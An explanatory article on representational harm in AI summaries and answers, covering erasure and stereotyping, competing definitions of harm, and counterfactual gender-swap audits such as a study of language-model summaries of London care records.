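# Representational harm in AI summaries and answers: how language models misrepresent groups and perspectives when they retell sources

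## What is representational harm, and what changes when a model retells the sources?

Representational harm is harm that a system does through the way it portrays a group of people or the group's members, for instance by stereotyping them, demeaning them or leaving them out. The term comes from research on fairness in machine learning. Researchers now apply it to language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text that generate text in response to a prompt. People use these models to shorten documents and to answer questions from web pages, so the model's wording often reaches a reader in place of the original. A portrayal can change on the way even when every statement stays true. Take an invented passage from a local newspaper:

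> Amina Yusuf, the engineer who designed the flood barrier, told Tuesday's council meeting that the barrier would fail within five years unless the council paid for repairs it had twice put off. Yusuf, who came to the country as a refugee in 2009, leads a team of twelve.

And a summary of it:

> A refugee who arrived in 2009 spoke at Tuesday's council meeting, voicing concern about the condition of the flood barrier.

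Nothing in the summary is false, but it omits Yusuf's profession and the council's part in the delay, and it opens with the detail least relevant to why she spoke. Readers see a worried refugee instead of the expert in the newspaper who gave the council a deadline. One such summary does little damage beyond Yusuf herself. If a system regularly omits refugees' professions but keeps those of other engineers, its readers will come to think that hardly any refugees are engineers.

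### Allocative and representational harm

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished representational harm from allocative harm in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*. Allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or opportunity, such as a job, a loan or a home, from members of some group. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) recount in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that much of the early work on fairness in machine learning dealt with this kind of harm. Many systems, such as search engines and programs that caption photographs, don't allocate resources or opportunities, but their descriptions can cause representational harm by shaping what people believe about a group and so the group's standing in society.

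Crawford took the argument further in a keynote at a large machine-learning conference the same year. According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), she held that biases in representation lie at the root of every form of allocative harm. For some years, researchers relied on this strong causal claim more than they tested it. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on stereotypes often cited a later effect that nobody had measured, typically on the screening of job applications.

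Blodgett and her co-authors, two of whom had helped to draw the original distinction, recommended that researchers treat representational harm as harmful in its own right instead of using those imagined effects to justify its importance. They drew partly on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who described stereotypes of Black women as "controlling images" that supply a justification for oppression. On that account, a stereotype helps to justify oppression even before anyone is denied a resource or opportunity. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, describe a case of representational harm without any loss of money or opportunity: an algorithm labels a loan applicant a credit risk, but the applicant gets the loan anyway. The label may still wrongly lower the applicant's opinion of themselves. Katzman and colleagues would describe the case differently, because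 for them representational harms concern the standing of whole groups and never a specific individual. Scholars still disagree about which harms count as representational.

There is more agreement on the main types, four of which matter most for text:

- Stereotyping attaches a trait to people because of their group, as if the trait came with membership. Katzman and colleagues cite image taggers that systematically labelled female doctors as nurses.
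- Demeaning casts a group as less worthy of respect. An image tagger does this when it applies the tag "costume" to a religious group's wedding clothes.
- Erasure plays down or leaves out a group, perspective or history that the text should have reflected.
- Flattening presents a varied group as though its members were all alike.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, count neutral and admiring generalisations as stereotypes too, including the "model minority" myth. Much of the use of the word "flattening" comes from *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), which compared four models of the time with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. It tested whether a model could stand in for people in surveys and user studies, which is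 a different task from summarising what people have written. Crawford's 2017 list, as given in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), also included under-representation and "ex-nomination", which means leaving the dominant group unnamed because it is treated as normal. A summariser does this if it mentions where people come from only when they are from outside the dominant group.

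Erasure is the type that best fits the Yusuf summary, and it is hard to detect. Corvi and colleagues point out that it often consists of a lack of representation, so there may be no offensive word for a reviewer or a filter to find. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a system that tags a photograph of women suffragists marching with "people", "walking" and "street". Every tag is correct, but together they miss what the photograph is about. Noticing this requires looking at the photograph, just as a reader has to go back to the newspaper to see that Yusuf is an engineer.

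### What search engines showed

Concern about how information systems portray people is older than language models. In 2011 Safiya Umoja Noble, a scholar of information and African American studies, searched Google for "black girls" and got a page of pornographic websites. She writes in *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) that she was looking for something that might interest a group of girls sitting nearby. Katzman and colleagues, citing her work, note that searches for "white girls" did not bring up such sites.

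In an interview with Chamberlain, published as *Do Google search results reflect racial bias?*, Noble argued that popularity only partly explained the search engine's results, so they did not simply reflect what users wanted. Site owners with money and technical skill could push their pages up the ranking, and many users could not tell advertisements from ordinary results. She added that most people never look past the first two pages. Her evidence was a set of searches made at particular moments, and she said the results had changed within two years. Even so, the searches showed that a ranking could demean a group without anyone having written a demeaning sentence for the purpose.

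Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) made a more systematic measurement in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. They downloaded the top 100 Google image results for a range of occupations in July 2013, paid workers to label the gender of the people shown, and compared the proportions for 45 occupations with United States labour statistics. The proportions were fairly close, but the images slightly exaggerated male majorities, and an occupation that was half women would have had about 45% women in its results. People whose gender matched the stereotype for an occupation also tended to look more professional in the images.

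Kay and colleagues then altered the results and showed them to participants, whose estimates of how many women worked in an occupation shifted by about 7% on average. This was a small change in belief after a brief exposure, but many later studies of language models never measured belief at all. Participants also rated results more highly when the images matched the stereotype, so a company that tuned its search engine to user satisfaction would have had some reason to keep showing stereotyped images.

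### From source to reader

Both studies concerned lists of items that the search engine chose and ordered but people had written or photographed. An answer engine is a search system that also has a language model write one answer from the pages it retrieves. The most widely used example is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results pages. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put their audience at more than 2.5 billion people a month in May 2026. That is Google's own count, and it includes people who searched without asking for a summary.

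When someone asks such a system whether the flood barrier is safe, it first retrieves texts by turning the question into one or more searches, ranking the pages it finds and passing some of them, often only extracts, to the model. If one newspaper reported Yusuf's warning and five websites reprinted the council's press release, the model may receive the council's account several times and hers not at all, and later steps are unlikely to restore it. An extract can also begin after the sentence that identified the speaker. Kay and colleagues made the general point that a search index that faithfully represents biased material will return the same bias, even with no prejudice in the algorithm or its designers. Noble's point about money also applies, since a council, unlike a resident, has a press office. Researchers have begun to audit which sites answer engines rely on. When a user pastes in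 a document and asks for a summary, retrieval is skipped because the user has already chosen the source.

Selection can also misrepresent people. Every summary omits most of its source, so whether it distorts depends on what it omits. Even an extractive summary, which copies sentences from the source unchanged, can distort through its choice of sentences. If it kept only the second sentence of the newspaper passage, it would present Yusuf as a refugee with a team of twelve and no stated profession. The problem gets worse with many sources. If the council receives 200 comments on the barrier and three come from families in the caravan park below it, a model that keeps whatever recurs most often will drop the comments from the people with the most to lose.

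Today's language models usually write abstractive summaries, which restate the source in new words. Rewording can distort a source in ways that copying cannot. Yusuf "told" the council that the barrier "would fail", but the summary has her "voicing concern", which turns her prediction into a feeling and drops its date. A phrase such as "after delays to repairs" would keep the delay but omit that the council caused it. Shortening "some residents" to "residents" flattens a divided town into one with a single opinion. Blodgett and colleagues draw on research in linguistics to argue that the name for a group not only identifies people but also marks the limits of the category and hints at its rank. For example, "an engineer who came as a refugee" and "a refugee" can refer to the same woman but imply a different social standing.

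Current models select what to include and reword it at the same time, as they generate text word by word. Their choices depend on patterns from training as well as on the source, and those patterns may favour the typical. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews work which found that models write about minority identities in more predictable ways and tend towards majority groups when a prompt leaves identity open. Those findings mostly concern text that models compose freely. The tendency may be weaker in summaries, because the source constrains what the model writes, and measuring it there requires comparing summaries with their sources.

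Finally, the system presents one answer. Suppose retrieval went well this time and the model had three texts: the newspaper report, a council statement that the barrier passed its inspection in spring, and a letter from farmers downstream who complain that the barrier sends water onto their fields. The answer might read: "The barrier protected the town last winter and passed a recent inspection, though some have raised concerns about its long-term condition and wider effects." Again, nothing in it is false. But a reader who had seen the three texts in a list would have known that the engineer and the council contradict each other, and that the council would have to pay if she is right, and could have weighed their claims. The merged answer presents the inspection as fact without attributing it to the council, and refers to the engineer who designed the barrier only as "some". It leaves out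 even more of what the farmers said. They were asking a different question, whom the barrier keeps safe, and the answer mentions it only as "wider effects".

The list of search results had its own faults, as Noble's searches showed. Someone who used to open only the top result may now see two or three positions in one answer, and models can present them well. Dhingra distinguishes variety across answers, where repeating a request brings different responses, from variety within a single answer that includes several perspectives, and notes that current models lean towards the second. So all the views may be present, but the reader no longer controls their order and weight. If the system gives much the same answer to everyone who asks, they all see the views in much the same proportions.

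Links to the sources are the usual remedy, but they help only if people follow them. In a Reuters Institute survey, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from a search engine. Most of that gap reflects how few people get news from chatbots at all, about 9% in those markets. Among those who do, somewhat under half say they click through often, though people may overstate such habits. Compared with search users, they were less likely to click for more detail and more likely to click to verify the news or find out about its source. People check in this way when they doubt what they have read, and the summary of Yusuf's speech gives them very little reason to.

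## When does a change or omission in a summary count as a harm?

Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is not a harm merely because someone would have liked to keep the detail. The summary of Amina Yusuf's speech omitted her team of twelve and the fact that she is an engineer. No one would say that leaving out the team harmed refugees, but leaving out her profession seems worse. Explaining the difference requires a criterion for harm, and for years research on language technology offered little beyond phrases such as "lack of adequate representation", which leave "adequate" undefined.

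### A definition of erasure in six parts

In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) tried to define erasure for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They reviewed how scholars in linguistics, law, sociology and computing had used the word, and tested their ideas on examples of system output. Under their definition, a text erases something by playing it down compared with an alternative text that would do less to repeat an undesirable social pattern. Both texts must reflect the information that the task calls for. Anyone who alleges erasure must therefore specify six things. Their main example is a news summary containing the sentence "He then died in an officer-involved shooting".

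| Part | What it specifies | In the police example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what the text plays down | The role of police officers in the death |
| Object of analysis | The text under examination | The summary |
| Background conditions | Social or historical patterns that the text ought not to repeat | News media playing down police use of deadly force |
| Base knowledge | The information that the text should reflect | The news article |
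| Alternative | A text that fits the base knowledge and repeats the pattern less | "police officers shot and killed him" |
| De-emphasis | How the text plays the target down, compared with the alternative | Grammar that hides who fired |

A summary can harm a group other than the one it misrepresents. Here the summary plays down the role of the police, which harms the people they shoot. Liu and colleagues similarly say that histories that leave out the colonial powers harm Indigenous peoples rather than those powers.

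The argument depends mostly on the background conditions, because without them "officer-involved shooting" is only vague. The evidence for them here is unusually good. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) analysed transcripts of United States television news from 2013 to 2019, covering about 6,000 police killings and 8,000 other homicides. The study looked for four kinds of sentence that obscure responsibility: the passive ("a man was killed by a police officer"), the passive with no killer mentioned, the noun phrase ("deadly officer-involved shooting") and the verb that doesn't require mentioning a killer ("a man dies"). The sentence in the table combines the last two. At least one of the four appeared in 35.6% of stories about police killings and 28.8% of stories about civilian ones. The researchers counted civilian homicides only where the story identified a suspect,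 since a reporter who doesn't know who fired has to leave the killer out. The gap was wider in opening sentences, where obscuring language was 40% more common for police killings.

They also tested whether the grammar affects readers, in an online experiment with 2,402 people in March 2022. Participants read different versions of a story about a police killing. When the story mentioned no weapon, those who read the obscuring versions held the officer less responsible and were less supportive of penalties. The effect was larger when the wording obscured more, and smaller when the person killed had been armed.

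All of this concerns journalism. Liu and colleagues adapted their example from writing about the news media, and they leave open whether summarisers repeat the pattern. Their procedure is also weak because it lets an analyst start from a sentence that feels wrong and then search the literature for a pattern to condemn it. Someone who searches long enough will usually find one. The police example avoids this problem because Moreno-Medina and colleagues measured the pattern against a comparison group, which has not been done for many allegations of erasure.

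### Omissions that are not erasure

If the newspaper had never mentioned that Yusuf came to the country as a refugee, a summary could not have erased that fact, even if some readers would have liked to know it. Any complaint about the omission would belong with the newspaper. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that it is unreasonable to accuse a summary of erasing people's nationalities if the article doesn't mention them.

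What counts as base knowledge depends on the task. Users may expect a general question-answering system to know about non-Western traditions even if the best accounts are in languages that its developers never trained it on. An omission that is blameless in a summary of one document can therefore be erasure in an answer presented as covering the whole subject. People disagree about what a given task involves, so this part of the definition is open to dispute too.

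An omission may not count as erasure even when the source contains the missing information. One article that Liu and colleagues examined reports that men posing as police officers were robbing foreign tourists in Edinburgh. The victims included a Chilean man and two Chinese tourists, and the article describes the suspects as southern European. PreSumm, a summarisation system from 2019, reduced this to incidents "involving tourists and tourists". It dropped every nationality and also the fake police officers, which made the summary useless as a warning. Although the summary was bad, Liu and colleagues declined to call the missing nationalities erasure, because they could not identify an unjust pattern that the omission would repeat and were unsure that including the nationalities would be better.

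Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about an article on an attack at a bar in Florida, where a white man allegedly told a Black man that the bar "wasn't for blacks" and hit him with a bottle. They summarised the article with BART, a language model of about the same age, and the summary described the victim as white. They argue that this is erasure as well as a factual error, because American media often underreport or misreport racially motivated attacks, and the summary turns such an attack into a story that makes no sense. Both systems are too old to show how often current models make such mistakes, but the cases help separate error from erasure. So does another case, which circulated on social media in 2024. Asked for three female researchers in deep learning, Claude and ChatGPT each included Yoshua Bengio, who is a man. Under the definition, the mistake erased whichever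 woman would have had his place, since women in science are already under-represented. Liu and colleagues found it harder to argue that the mistake erased Bengio's own gender, because they knew of no harmful pattern that it would repeat.

### In the text or in the reader

Liu and colleagues mostly examine outputs and say little about their effects. Corvi and colleagues separate outputs from effects using speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in lectures published in 1962. When someone at dinner asks "Can you pass the salt?", the theory distinguishes the words (the locution), the request the speaker makes with them (the illocution), and what happens as a result (the perlocution). Somebody may pass the salt or do something else.

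For a language model, the illocution is the act of stereotyping, demeaning or erasing. The harm is a perlocution, which Corvi and colleagues call the "entrenchment" of a harmful social hierarchy, meaning that the hierarchy becomes more firmly established in the world. Since a model has no intentions, they define the meaning of its output by how human readers interpret it. They still hold that entrenchment happens as soon as the system generates the text, because each new portrayal of the hierarchy reinforces it. People's beliefs or feelings may change then or later.

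This makes auditing practical, since reviewers can classify outputs without tracking how they affect readers. The taxonomy covers the police example, under acts that spread accountability for a harm until nobody in particular bears it. Silent omissions fit less well. Corvi and colleagues hold that a text can entrench a hierarchy only if it foregrounds it, by mentioning or implying the hierarchy or a group within it. "A refugee who arrived in 2009" does that. But when the summary of 200 comments on the flood barrier drops the three from families in the caravan park, it mentions no group, and it is hard to see how it foregrounds a hierarchy. The definition by Liu and colleagues works better for this case, because it compares the summary with one that kept the families in. Corvi and colleagues also look for particular acts rather than differences in frequency, so their taxonomy would need adapting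 to catch a system that omits refugees' professions somewhat more often than other people's.

Chien and Danks define representational harm as damaging changes to how people think and feel about themselves and others. They criticize most definitions as "behaviorist" because these are based on observable conduct, such as derogatory language, discrimination or violence, and leave out what goes on in people's minds. Chien and Danks treat such conduct only as evidence of harm. In their case study, a user asks ChatGPT for famous soccer stars and gets Messi, Ronaldo and Neymar. The answer insults nobody, but a girl who plays might conclude that recognition in the sport is for men. They propose adapting existing psychological questionnaires, such as a four-item scale of perceived competence, and giving them before and after a conversation. They did not run such a test, so the harms they list for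 the soccer conversation are possibilities. They also concede that tracing a lasting change to one conversation could take years of follow-up.

The two catalogues are complementary, as Corvi and colleagues say, because one lists acts and the other lists effects, but the two accounts conflict over when a harm has occurred. If a system summarises thousands of articles overnight, one of them in demeaning terms, and nobody ever opens the file, Chien and Danks would find no harm because nobody's mind changed. Corvi and colleagues would say that entrenchment took place when the system generated the sentence, although this is hard to reconcile with their view that meaning depends on a reader. Chien and Danks can more easily find harm in the soccer answer, since one discouraged girl is enough for them, whereas Corvi and colleagues would need to show that a list of three men amounts to an act of stereotyping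 or erasing.

An auditor who follows Corvi and colleagues can identify a harm from the text alone, while one who follows Chien and Danks must study how the text affects people and can report only a risk of harm until then. Moreno-Medina and colleagues counted the wording and then tested readers, so the police example counts as a harm on either account. Few studies of summaries have tested readers, and whether the usual metrics can substitute for such tests is a separate problem.

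### Accuracy and population statistics

Neither account settles which portrayals are unjust. Researchers often judge whether a portrayal matches reality by using population statistics, as Kay and colleagues did when they compared image results with labour figures. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, argue that accuracy is the wrong final test. They take their test from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, who holds that a just society lets all its adult members "interact with one another as peers". A portrayal is unjust when it lowers a group's standing and so gets in the way of this. Inaccuracy is a useful warning sign, but accurate portrayals may also lower a group's standing, and some inaccurate ones may not affect anyone's.

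Engelmann and Susser's example of an accurate representation comes from Noble's early research, in which image searches for "doctors" returned mostly men and searches for "nurses" mostly women, roughly matching the American workforce. They argue that such pictures can still help to keep women in lower-status roles, so there is a case for showing a more even mix than exists. They admit that there are reasonable arguments against this, including the loss of reliability and trust, and say that people would have to decide collectively.

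The choice of statistical standard also needs a justification. Liu and colleagues criticise a study of "geographical erasure" that compared how likely a model was to complete "I am from" with a given country against that country's share of the world's English speakers. They ask why that distribution should be the standard rather than, say, where the model's users come from. Research by Qadri and colleagues on cultural erasure also leaves its standard unclear, so Liu and colleagues had to infer what a better output would look like.

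Chien and Danks reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They would measure harm against a "moral baseline" of what people are justly entitled to, rather than against the status quo. If a model describes computer scientists only as white or Asian men, a more varied answer takes something away from those men, but on this view they aren't harmed because they had no claim to it. Chien and Danks also warn against deleting every unflattering association. If a lending system no longer accounted for the link between low education and credit risk, it might approve loans for people without the support they would need to repay them.

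These arguments are mainly about systems that depict people freely, and they apply to fewer choices when a system is retelling a source. Equal standing can't justify changing what happened. If an article reports on five surgeons and all five are men, no theory of justice justifies turning two of them into women in the summary. But a summariser does choose what to include and how to word it, and equal standing can be a reason to keep "engineer" in a summary of Yusuf's speech, or to name who fired a gun.

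### Who decides which summary is better

Liu and colleagues leave all six parts of their definition to "practitioners", in effect whoever builds or audits the system. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, a draft on the moral judgements of language models, explains why that choice is never neutral. Calling an output biased assumes some standard, such as equal treatment, proportional representation, need or the repair of past wrongs, and these standards give different answers. A model that always uses the language of inclusion and tolerance may be expressing one defensible moral tradition among several. Neuman warns that calling its output unbiased would make that tradition the standard for judging all the others.

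Journalists have come close to agreeing that they should avoid the phrase "officer-involved shooting". The Associated Press, a news agency whose rules many American newsrooms follow, added it to its stylebook in 2017 as an example of jargon to avoid, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *officer involved shooting*. In August 2020, the agency told reporters to drop the phrase and ask who did the shooting, according to HuffPost's *Major Media Outlets Can’t Stop Describing Police Violence As ‘Officer-Involved’ Incidents*. The board of the National Association of Black Journalists (NABJ) passed a resolution recognising that the phrase can harm victims of excessive force. An auditor who prefers "police officers shot and killed him" can therefore cite both the Associated Press's rule and the position of a journalists' association whose community has a particular stake in the matter.

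Most cases have no such backing. A Chilean visitor to Edinburgh would probably want the summary to warn that the thieves target foreigners. A Spaniard or Greek living in the city might not want it to repeat where the suspects supposedly came from. "Thieves posing as police officers are robbing foreign tourists" would satisfy both, but it omits a detail that might help someone recognise the men. Yusuf's case is harder because members of the same community could disagree. Some refugees in the town may want the summary to mention how she arrived, since an engineer who came as a refugee counters a stereotype. Others may feel she has earned the right to be described simply as an engineer. Both sides have the facts right, and a vote among refugees would only impose the majority's preference on the rest.

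The usual proposal is to consult the people concerned, which Engelmann and Susser support while listing its limits. The institution that runs the consultation picks the participants, sets the questions and decides whether the answers change anything. Standard training methods then average people's ratings into a single score, so a real disagreement becomes a middle position that perhaps nobody holds. Under Fraser's principle, a group cannot claim recognition that lowers the standing of outsiders or of its own members, as when a religious minority seeks approval for practices that subordinate women. But the principle doesn't settle the conflict between the two groups of refugees, whose wishes are both decent. Engelmann and Susser accept this, and say that the answer has to come from public argument rather than a metric. That may be right for a society over decades, but a summariser needs a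 default today, and in practice its developer sets one. The developer should at least publish that default and let people challenge it.

When the dispute concerns one person, that person's own words can help. In 2013 the British diver Tom Daley announced that he was in a relationship with a man, and later added "of course I still fancy girls". Most of the British print media called him gay, which researchers cited by Liu and colleagues criticised as erasing bisexuality. Liu and colleagues caution that "bisexual" is also an interpretation of his public statements at the time and could be wrong. A summary can avoid both labels by reporting what Daley said. This isn't possible when the source describes people without quoting them.

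### Faithfulness to the source or correction of its bias

Much of the disagreement is about whether a summary should be judged only against its source. On a narrow standard, it should convey what the source says, in roughly the same proportions, and correct nothing. The great advantage of this standard is that anyone can check it by comparing the two texts, and people who disagree about politics can often agree on the result. Even this standard rules out the summary that dropped Yusuf's profession and the one that changed the race of the man in the bar. It also serves readers who want to know how the source describes things. For example, a researcher studying a newspaper's coverage of the police would be misled if the summariser replaced "officer-involved shooting" with a better phrase without saying so.

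Well-meant corrections can also cause harm. Liu and colleagues cite research on translations of Iranian women's fiction, in which softening sexist language risked removing the depiction of domestic violence. If a summariser left out the remark about who the bar was for to avoid offence, the summary would also lose the reason for the hate crime charge.

The argument for a wider standard is that a faithful summary of an unjust text passes the injustice on. Moreno-Medina and colleagues compared television reports with statements that six police departments had issued about the same shootings, and found that the more a statement obscured, the more the coverage did. They found no effect of station ownership and little sign that the audience's politics mattered. The wording most likely came from the police. If a model then summarizes the news report, the police wording reaches more readers, yet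 under the narrow standard neither the station nor the model has done anything wrong.

In 2021 police in Los Angeles shot and killed Daniel Elena Lopez and Valentina Orellana-Peralta, a 14-year-old girl in a dressing room behind him. In a statement that Moreno-Medina and colleagues quote, the department's media office wrote that "one of the officer's rounds penetrated a wall", and that officers then found a girl "who was struck by gunfire". The passage never connects the bullet with the girl. The summary "A girl was struck by gunfire during an officer-involved shooting" would be faithful to the statement and would also leave out who shot her. "Police shot and killed a 14-year-old girl" would be true, but a reader could not confirm it from the statement.

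The definition by Liu and colleagues permits better wording but not extra facts, because an alternative has to reflect the base knowledge as well as avoid the pattern. If the statement is all the system has, it can't use the second version. It could still write a third: "Police say an officer's bullet went through a wall and that they found a 14-year-old girl shot on the other side. They do not say whose bullet hit her." Similarly, the Associated Press rule of 2020 recommends that reporters say so explicitly when information about a shooting is missing.

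A strict defender of the narrow standard could object that every source leaves something unsaid, so a summariser that points out gaps has to choose which ones. That is correct, and the choice again raises the question of which patterns matter. The problem is milder here, though, because a reader can at least verify that the gap exists. It also shrinks when the system has more sources. An answer engine that has also retrieved reports of how the girl died can say that police killed her and remain faithful to what it read.

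## Does a model describe the same person differently when only gender or ethnicity changes?

A summary shouldn't describe two people differently when the source gives the same information about both, whether summaries should stick to their sources or correct them. Researchers check for this with a counterfactual test, in which they change one trait in the input, such as gender, and compare the outputs. An auditor could change Amina Yusuf to Adam Yusuf in a copy of the newspaper report on the flood barrier, have a model summarise both versions, and see whether it keeps the word "engineer" more often for Adam. The test requires agreement that the trait should make no difference, but it doesn't require population statistics or agreement on the ideal summary.

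### How the test works

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, takes the definition of a fair result from earlier work by Kusner and colleagues. A system is fair towards a person if each possible output would have been just as likely had the person belonged to another group, with everything else unchanged. In symbols, for every output y:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a, X = x)

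Here Ŷ is the output, A is the trait, a is its actual value (say, female), a′ is the alternative value, and X is everything else about the person. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that nobody can observe the alternative version of a real patient. However, we can give a language model both versions of a text. If the outputs reliably differ, the change of trait caused the difference, although the test can't show why the model responded to it.

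In practice the test has four steps:

1. Choose sources in which the trait shouldn't matter. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-department triage, excludes pregnancy and prostate complaints because a patient of the other sex would be implausible.
2. Change the trait and nothing else. A name can suggest ethnicity or class as well as gender, so *EQUITRIAGE* also makes separate swaps. In one, Keisha keeps her name but becomes male. In another, she becomes Aaliyah and remains a Black woman, which shows how far the model reacts to a new name alone.
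3. Give the model both versions with the same instructions, many times over.
4. Score the summaries and compare the scores of the two versions.

Repetition matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different summaries. Suppose a model mentions Yusuf's profession in 70% of its summaries, whatever her first name. An auditor who generates one summary of each version will find the profession in one and not the other 42% of the time. In half of those cases, the profession will be missing from Amina's summary, which will look like bias. With 100 summaries of each version, chance alone would produce a gap of 20 percentage points or more in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Testing many documents also averages out the random variation.

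Some auditors control the randomness in a model's output. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) switched it off, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) compared patients using the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. But a single fixed output may not be typical of what users see, and even a trivial edit can change the model's wording. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that systems that rank résumés sometimes reacted as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics, such as typing errors, as to a change of race or gender. An auditor who doesn't test such unrelated changes can mistake general instability for prejudice.

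### Care records from a London council

Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, ran the test on real records, using short descriptions of older people's care needs that social workers at a London local authority wrote between 2010 and 2020. Rickman removed those that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, then used Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, to correct the spelling of the rest and write a gender-swapped version of each. A program then discarded every pair in which corresponding sentences had different word counts, ignoring words such as "man" and "woman". That left records of 617 people with a mean age of 82.5, of whom 361 were women.

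Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma date from 2024, while Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019, served as benchmarks. The models produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, gives the figure as 29,616 pairs, and news reports repeated it.

One pair of Gemma's summaries describes an 84-year-old who lives alone. Mr Smith has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Gemma wrote of Mrs Smith, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Both descriptions could be true of the same person, since someone with poor mobility and several illnesses may still manage to wash and dress. But a social worker would probably want to arrange some help after reading about Mr Smith, and might not after reading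 about Mrs Smith.

This pair proves little by itself, because Rickman ran the models with their default randomness and Gemma might have called Mr Smith independent on another run. The evidence comes from the pattern across all the pairs, which Rickman measured through sentiment, themes and individual words.

Sentiment tools score how positive or negative a text is. Rickman first tried three of them on the original notes and dropped one that gave different scores to the male and female versions of the same text. On the remaining two, which run from 0 to 1, Gemma's summaries of women scored higher than its summaries of men by 0.007 (Regard) and 0.042 (SiEBERT). These differences are small, and the two tools' scores barely correlated overall (0.09). A more positive summary also doesn't necessarily benefit the person described, because leaving out an illness makes a description more positive.

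To measure themes, Rickman counted words from four lists. The original notes used each term equally often for both genders, so any gender difference in the summaries came from the model.

| Terms counted | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
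| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. Some individual words differed much more. "Complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. "Despite", as in the summary of Mrs Smith, appeared 753 times for women and 478 times for men. "Text" had one of the largest differences, with 5,042 uses for women and 2,726 for men, because Gemma more often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing him.

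Gemma also replaced specific illnesses with vague descriptions. It wrote that a man went into hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but that the woman had "subsequent health complications". To check whether the model had invented illnesses for men, Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the notes. He found only 18 cases across the four models, 11 of them in summaries of women, so Gemma had mostly left out women's conditions rather than invented men's.

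Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or any single word. This is evidence of similar treatment, because the same tests found differences in Gemma's summaries of the same notes, and Llama 3's counts of mental health terms for men and women were within 1% of each other. Rickman also generated about 400 synthetic case notes so that others could repeat the analysis, and these again showed differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3. Llama 3 had also prepared the texts, but the check on sentence lengths makes this unlikely to explain the result. The models were similar in size (7 billion parameters for Gemma and 8 billion for Llama 3), so a small model of that generation could summarise these notes without treating men and women measurably differently. The finding may not apply to other material, as Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in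 Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content. Rickman also acknowledges that word counts can miss subtler framing.

The 2019 models fell in between, with some differences but no consistent direction. They tended to include different facts for men and women, whereas Gemma more often described the same facts in different words. In one pair, BART added a sentence saying the woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that is not statistically significant. A test of averages can miss a single damaging sentence, but as Rickman notes, even one such sentence could influence the person deciding on that woman's care.

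### How wording could affect care

Social services in England allocate care according to need, which social workers judge partly from the file. If a summary makes a woman's condition sound milder than it would make a man's, the worker may visit her later or offer fewer hours of help, and a representational harm could become an allocative one. Rickman didn't observe any care decisions, so this remains a prediction. It depends on the worker reading the summary instead of the notes and on the wording affecting the decision. A visit in person should correct some of the false impression, though Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect a full correction. It is also unclear which models councils use, according to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care*.

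The two kinds of harm may not affect the same people. In one pair, Gemma called Mr Smith "a disabled individual" and Mrs Smith "a wheelchair user". Many people would find her description more respectful, because it mentions equipment she uses instead of defining her by a disability. But in a file that determines how much care someone gets, his blunter description could get him more care. An auditor who checked only for demeaning language might conclude that Gemma was treating women better.

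### Three measures for news summaries

Rickman took the term "inclusion bias" from *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023), which examined how models summarise news about men and women. The paper first shows why real news articles make a poor test. In two standard collections, 62% and 74% of gendered words were male. Articles with more male words were more often about sport, and those with more female words were more often about family. Steen and Markert then simulated a sexist summariser that picked sentences about men from sports articles and sentences about women from family articles. On a common measure that scores equal numbers of male and female words as 0, or no bias, it scored 0.02 on one collection. A summariser that picked sentences at random scored 0.15. The sexist summariser looked fairer because it included more women, all of them in articles about families.

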